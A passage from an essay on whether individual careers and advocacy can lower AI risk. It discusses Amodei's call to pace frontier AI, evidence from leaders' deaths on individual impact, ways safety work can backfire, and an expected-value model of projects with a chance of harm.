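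Amodei's position explains much of the rest. Anybody could have written the essay, but only the head of an AI company could commit that company to the essay's first step. Even he would have had little reason to write it in 2023, when he saw little sense in slowing down because models were too weak to learn much from. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, expected the essay to be well received because others had prepared the way. One of them was Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation had just drawn wide attention to AI safety.

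### Why such stories mislead

People who want to know whether one person can matter tend to collect cases where one person did. Suppose that 1,000 people each spend a year trying to win over somebody powerful, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Journalists will write about anyone who succeeds and not about the rest. Somebody who reads ten such stories might conclude that the method usually works, even though it fails 99.9% of the time.

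One visible failure is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published in 2023. It asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. It attracted far more signatures than the 2026 letter, but the companies didn't pause. *AI 2027* offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios, and an estimate of what scenario-writing achieves should include the influence of those scenarios too.

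Hindsight makes the successes look more fragile than they were. The party looks like a turning point because we know what DeepMind became. We don't know which other investor would have said yes in 2011, because Hassabis never had to ask. Working backwards also makes it easy to find a decisive person. If Thiel's cheque depended on twenty earlier events, twenty people could each claim that DeepMind wouldn't exist without them, including people whose part was minor.

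The opposite mistake is to assume that somebody else would always have done the same thing. Gray was only a few hours behind Bell in filing for a telephone patent, but nobody has identified a second company that would have taken DeepMind's place even within a year. A single case history can't settle whether a person was replaceable, because it doesn't show what would have happened without them.

### When national leaders die

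A better approach is to choose the cases before looking at the results. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) did this by starting with every national leader they could find since the Second World War and looking at those who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. As in the studies of star scientists, these deaths make a useful test because their timing has little to do with the state of the economy, unlike the timing of an election defeat or a coup.

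Economists collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, according to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*. Illness killed 65 of them in office, and accidents killed another 12. A successor may be better or worse than the leader who died, so the average change in economic growth could be zero even if leaders had a large effect on it. The economists therefore had to test whether growth shifted in either direction after these deaths more than it normally does.

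It did, and the effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. *Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank paper, reports an implied standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points in leaders' contributions to annual growth. If contributions follow a bell curve, two leaders picked at random differ by 1.7 points on average. After ten years, a country would be about 18% richer under the better of the two than under the other. This comparison already allows for replacement, because another leader takes over in every case.

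Individuals in powerful posts can matter a lot, even in countries with millions of people and long-established institutions. Studies of scientists' deaths had more mixed results because outsiders made up for much of the loss, whereas only one person at a time can hold a national leader's post.

Whether the finding applies to the head of an AI company depends on how constrained that person is. Few people inside the company can overrule a chief executive, but *Pacing the Frontier* says every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In that respect, a chief executive is more like a democratic leader than an autocrat. Amodei could open Anthropic to evaluators by himself, but his second and third steps depend on other companies and governments.

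A student has to multiply the value of such a post by the small chance of getting it. *Leader Value Added* also cautions that the overall result reveals little about any particular leader, because a country's growth depends on so much else. And on a bell curve centred on zero, half of leaders do worse than average, so evidence that someone has influence doesn't show that the influence is good.

### How safety work can raise the risk

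Safety work can also increase the risk. Doubt about whether an action raises or lowers the risk is called sign uncertainty. Some critics think much of the field's work has been harmful, and they point largely to the companies founded by people worried about AI. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google with AI, and Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Each new company hired talented people, raised money and gave the others another competitor to stay ahead of.

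Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic by describing a "race to the top", in which other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes and copy its practices to compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

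The net effect then depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose Anthropic's example lowers the risk by one percentage point, but its competition brings dangerous AI forward, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.2 points. If dangerous AI arrives six months sooner, the company raises the risk by 0.2 points overall. If it arrives only three months sooner, the company lowers the risk by 0.4 points. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports his view. He also has a financial interest in it, since, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, the company had filed a confidential draft for a possible share offering before his first essay.

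Founding an organization carries a further risk when many people could each decide to do it independently. Suppose a new laboratory would do harm, and each of ten potential founders has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A founder can reduce the risk by asking why other capable people have decided against the same idea.

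A second charge is that some safety research makes AI products easier to sell. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, because they wanted systems that do what people intend. The method also helped make ChatGPT useful to the general public, and ChatGPT's success brought a great deal of money into the AI race. Defenders answer that companies would soon have developed something similar for commercial reasons. That is plausible, but it reduces the researchers' credit as well as their blame. If a company would have found the method a year later, its inventors are responsible for only one year of faster sales and better-behaved models.

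Work can also do harm by falsely reassuring people. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, has disclosed that if an OpenAI employee contacts its staff without prior approval, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An official who has heard only that the assessors are "embedded" may greatly overestimate how much they see. Suppose the assessors would catch a dangerous fault 20% of the time, but a government cancels an inspection that would have caught it 30% of the time because they are there. Even if the assessors did their work well, the chance of catching the fault would fall from 30% to 20%.

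OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects their access to deepen. It already gives assessors some unreleased models, source code and training data. An outside group with partial access will find some faults that outsiders would otherwise miss, and it can prevent most of the false reassurance by stating plainly what it couldn't examine.

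Advocacy can turn people against the cause. By Alberto's account, President Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei had proposed, and China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A leader who has publicly refused something may find it harder to accept later. But Trump might have said the same without Amodei's essay, and the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents that same month.

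A warning with a date can damage trust in later warnings. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, with somewhat later median estimates. Its team later moved their forecast for fully autonomous coding to the early 2030s, according to Antena 3. In September 2026, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Most people will remember the title but not these details, and if 2027 passes uneventfully, some of them will trust the next warning less.

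Successful advocacy could also produce bad policy. For example, a rule that slowed only the most careful companies would be worse than no rule. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues responded to the July letter with measures they think would be worth taking even if the danger turns out to be small. They weren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, partly because governments might implement it badly.

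These arguments are strongest against founding laboratories and doing research that speeds up products, but they aren't reasons to reject all AI safety work. A critic who thinks early safety researchers made things worse by joining the race might still want more people to test models independently or work on international agreements. Even if past work did more harm than good, that doesn't show that future work will.

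### Putting harm into the calculation

To include harm, let e be the chance that a project affects the risk at all, and k the chance that an effect, if there is one, is harmful. Let B be the number of microdooms a good effect averts and H the number a harmful effect adds. The expected number averted is

e × [(1 − k) × B − k × H]

Rethink Priorities (2023) built a model for comparing charitable projects that includes a chance of harm. Users of the model have quoted its default inputs for a small project on AI misalignment as a 96.4% chance of no effect (so e in the formula is 3.6%) and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good (so k is 30%). These inputs give the project a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. The defaults are placeholders that users can replace.

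Suppose a good effect averts 100 microdooms and a harmful one adds 100 (both figures are invented). In the table, e stays at 3.6% and only the chance that an effect is harmful changes.

| Chance that an effect is harmful | Net microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 |
| 10% | 2.9 |
| 30% (the default) | 1.4 |
| 40% | 0.7 |
| 45% | 0.4 |
| 49% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | −0.7 |

At the default 30% chance of harm, the project is worth 40% of what it would be worth with no chance of harm. Raising that chance to 40% halves the value, and raising it from 45% to 49% divides the value by five. Few people could justify choosing 45% over 49% for a real project, so when the chance of harm is close to one half, the estimate is almost useless as a guide to how much good the project does. The same factor applies to careers. Jurkovic's logarithmic model gives 16 microdooms for a newcomer to a field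 of 1,100. With a 30% chance of an equally large harm, that falls to 6.4, and with a 45% chance it falls to 1.6.

Good and harmful effects can differ in size. Users also quote a default that makes a harmful effect 30% as large as a good one, which raises the result in the example from 1.4 to 2.2 microdooms averted. The project would then be worth doing unless its chance of causing harm exceeded 77%. If harms were three times as large as benefits, which is conceivable for someone who starts a new AI company, the limit would be 25%, and a project with the default 30% chance of harm would increase risk by 0.7 microdooms.

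Being unsure about k doesn't lower the expected value any further, because only the average of its possible values matters. But people who especially want to avoid making things worse may give harm more weight. If they weight each microdoom caused twice as heavily as each one averted, the project in the example is still slightly positive, at 0.4. If they weight it three times as heavily, the project is negative.

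Projects whose chance of harm is near one half have low average value, so it is also worth finding out which ones are harmful. If an outside reviewer stops 80% of the harmful projects and wrongly stops 10% of the good ones, the average value per proposed project rises from 1.4 to 2.1 microdooms at the default chance of harm. When the chance of harm is 49%, the value rises from 0.07 to 1.3, or about 18 times, so a few days of review can be worth more than the project itself.

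The people in a field can also share a mistake. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 70% chance of lowering the risk by three microdooms and a 30% chance of raising it by three. If their errors are independent, the field will almost certainly lower the risk by about 1,200 microdooms. If they all rely on the same assumption, such as the belief that careful companies make the whole industry more careful, there is a 70% chance that they lower the risk by 3,000 microdooms and a 30% chance that they raise it by 3,000. The expected value is the same in both cases, but in the second, hiring more people who share the assumption doesn't make the field any more likely to lower the risk overall.
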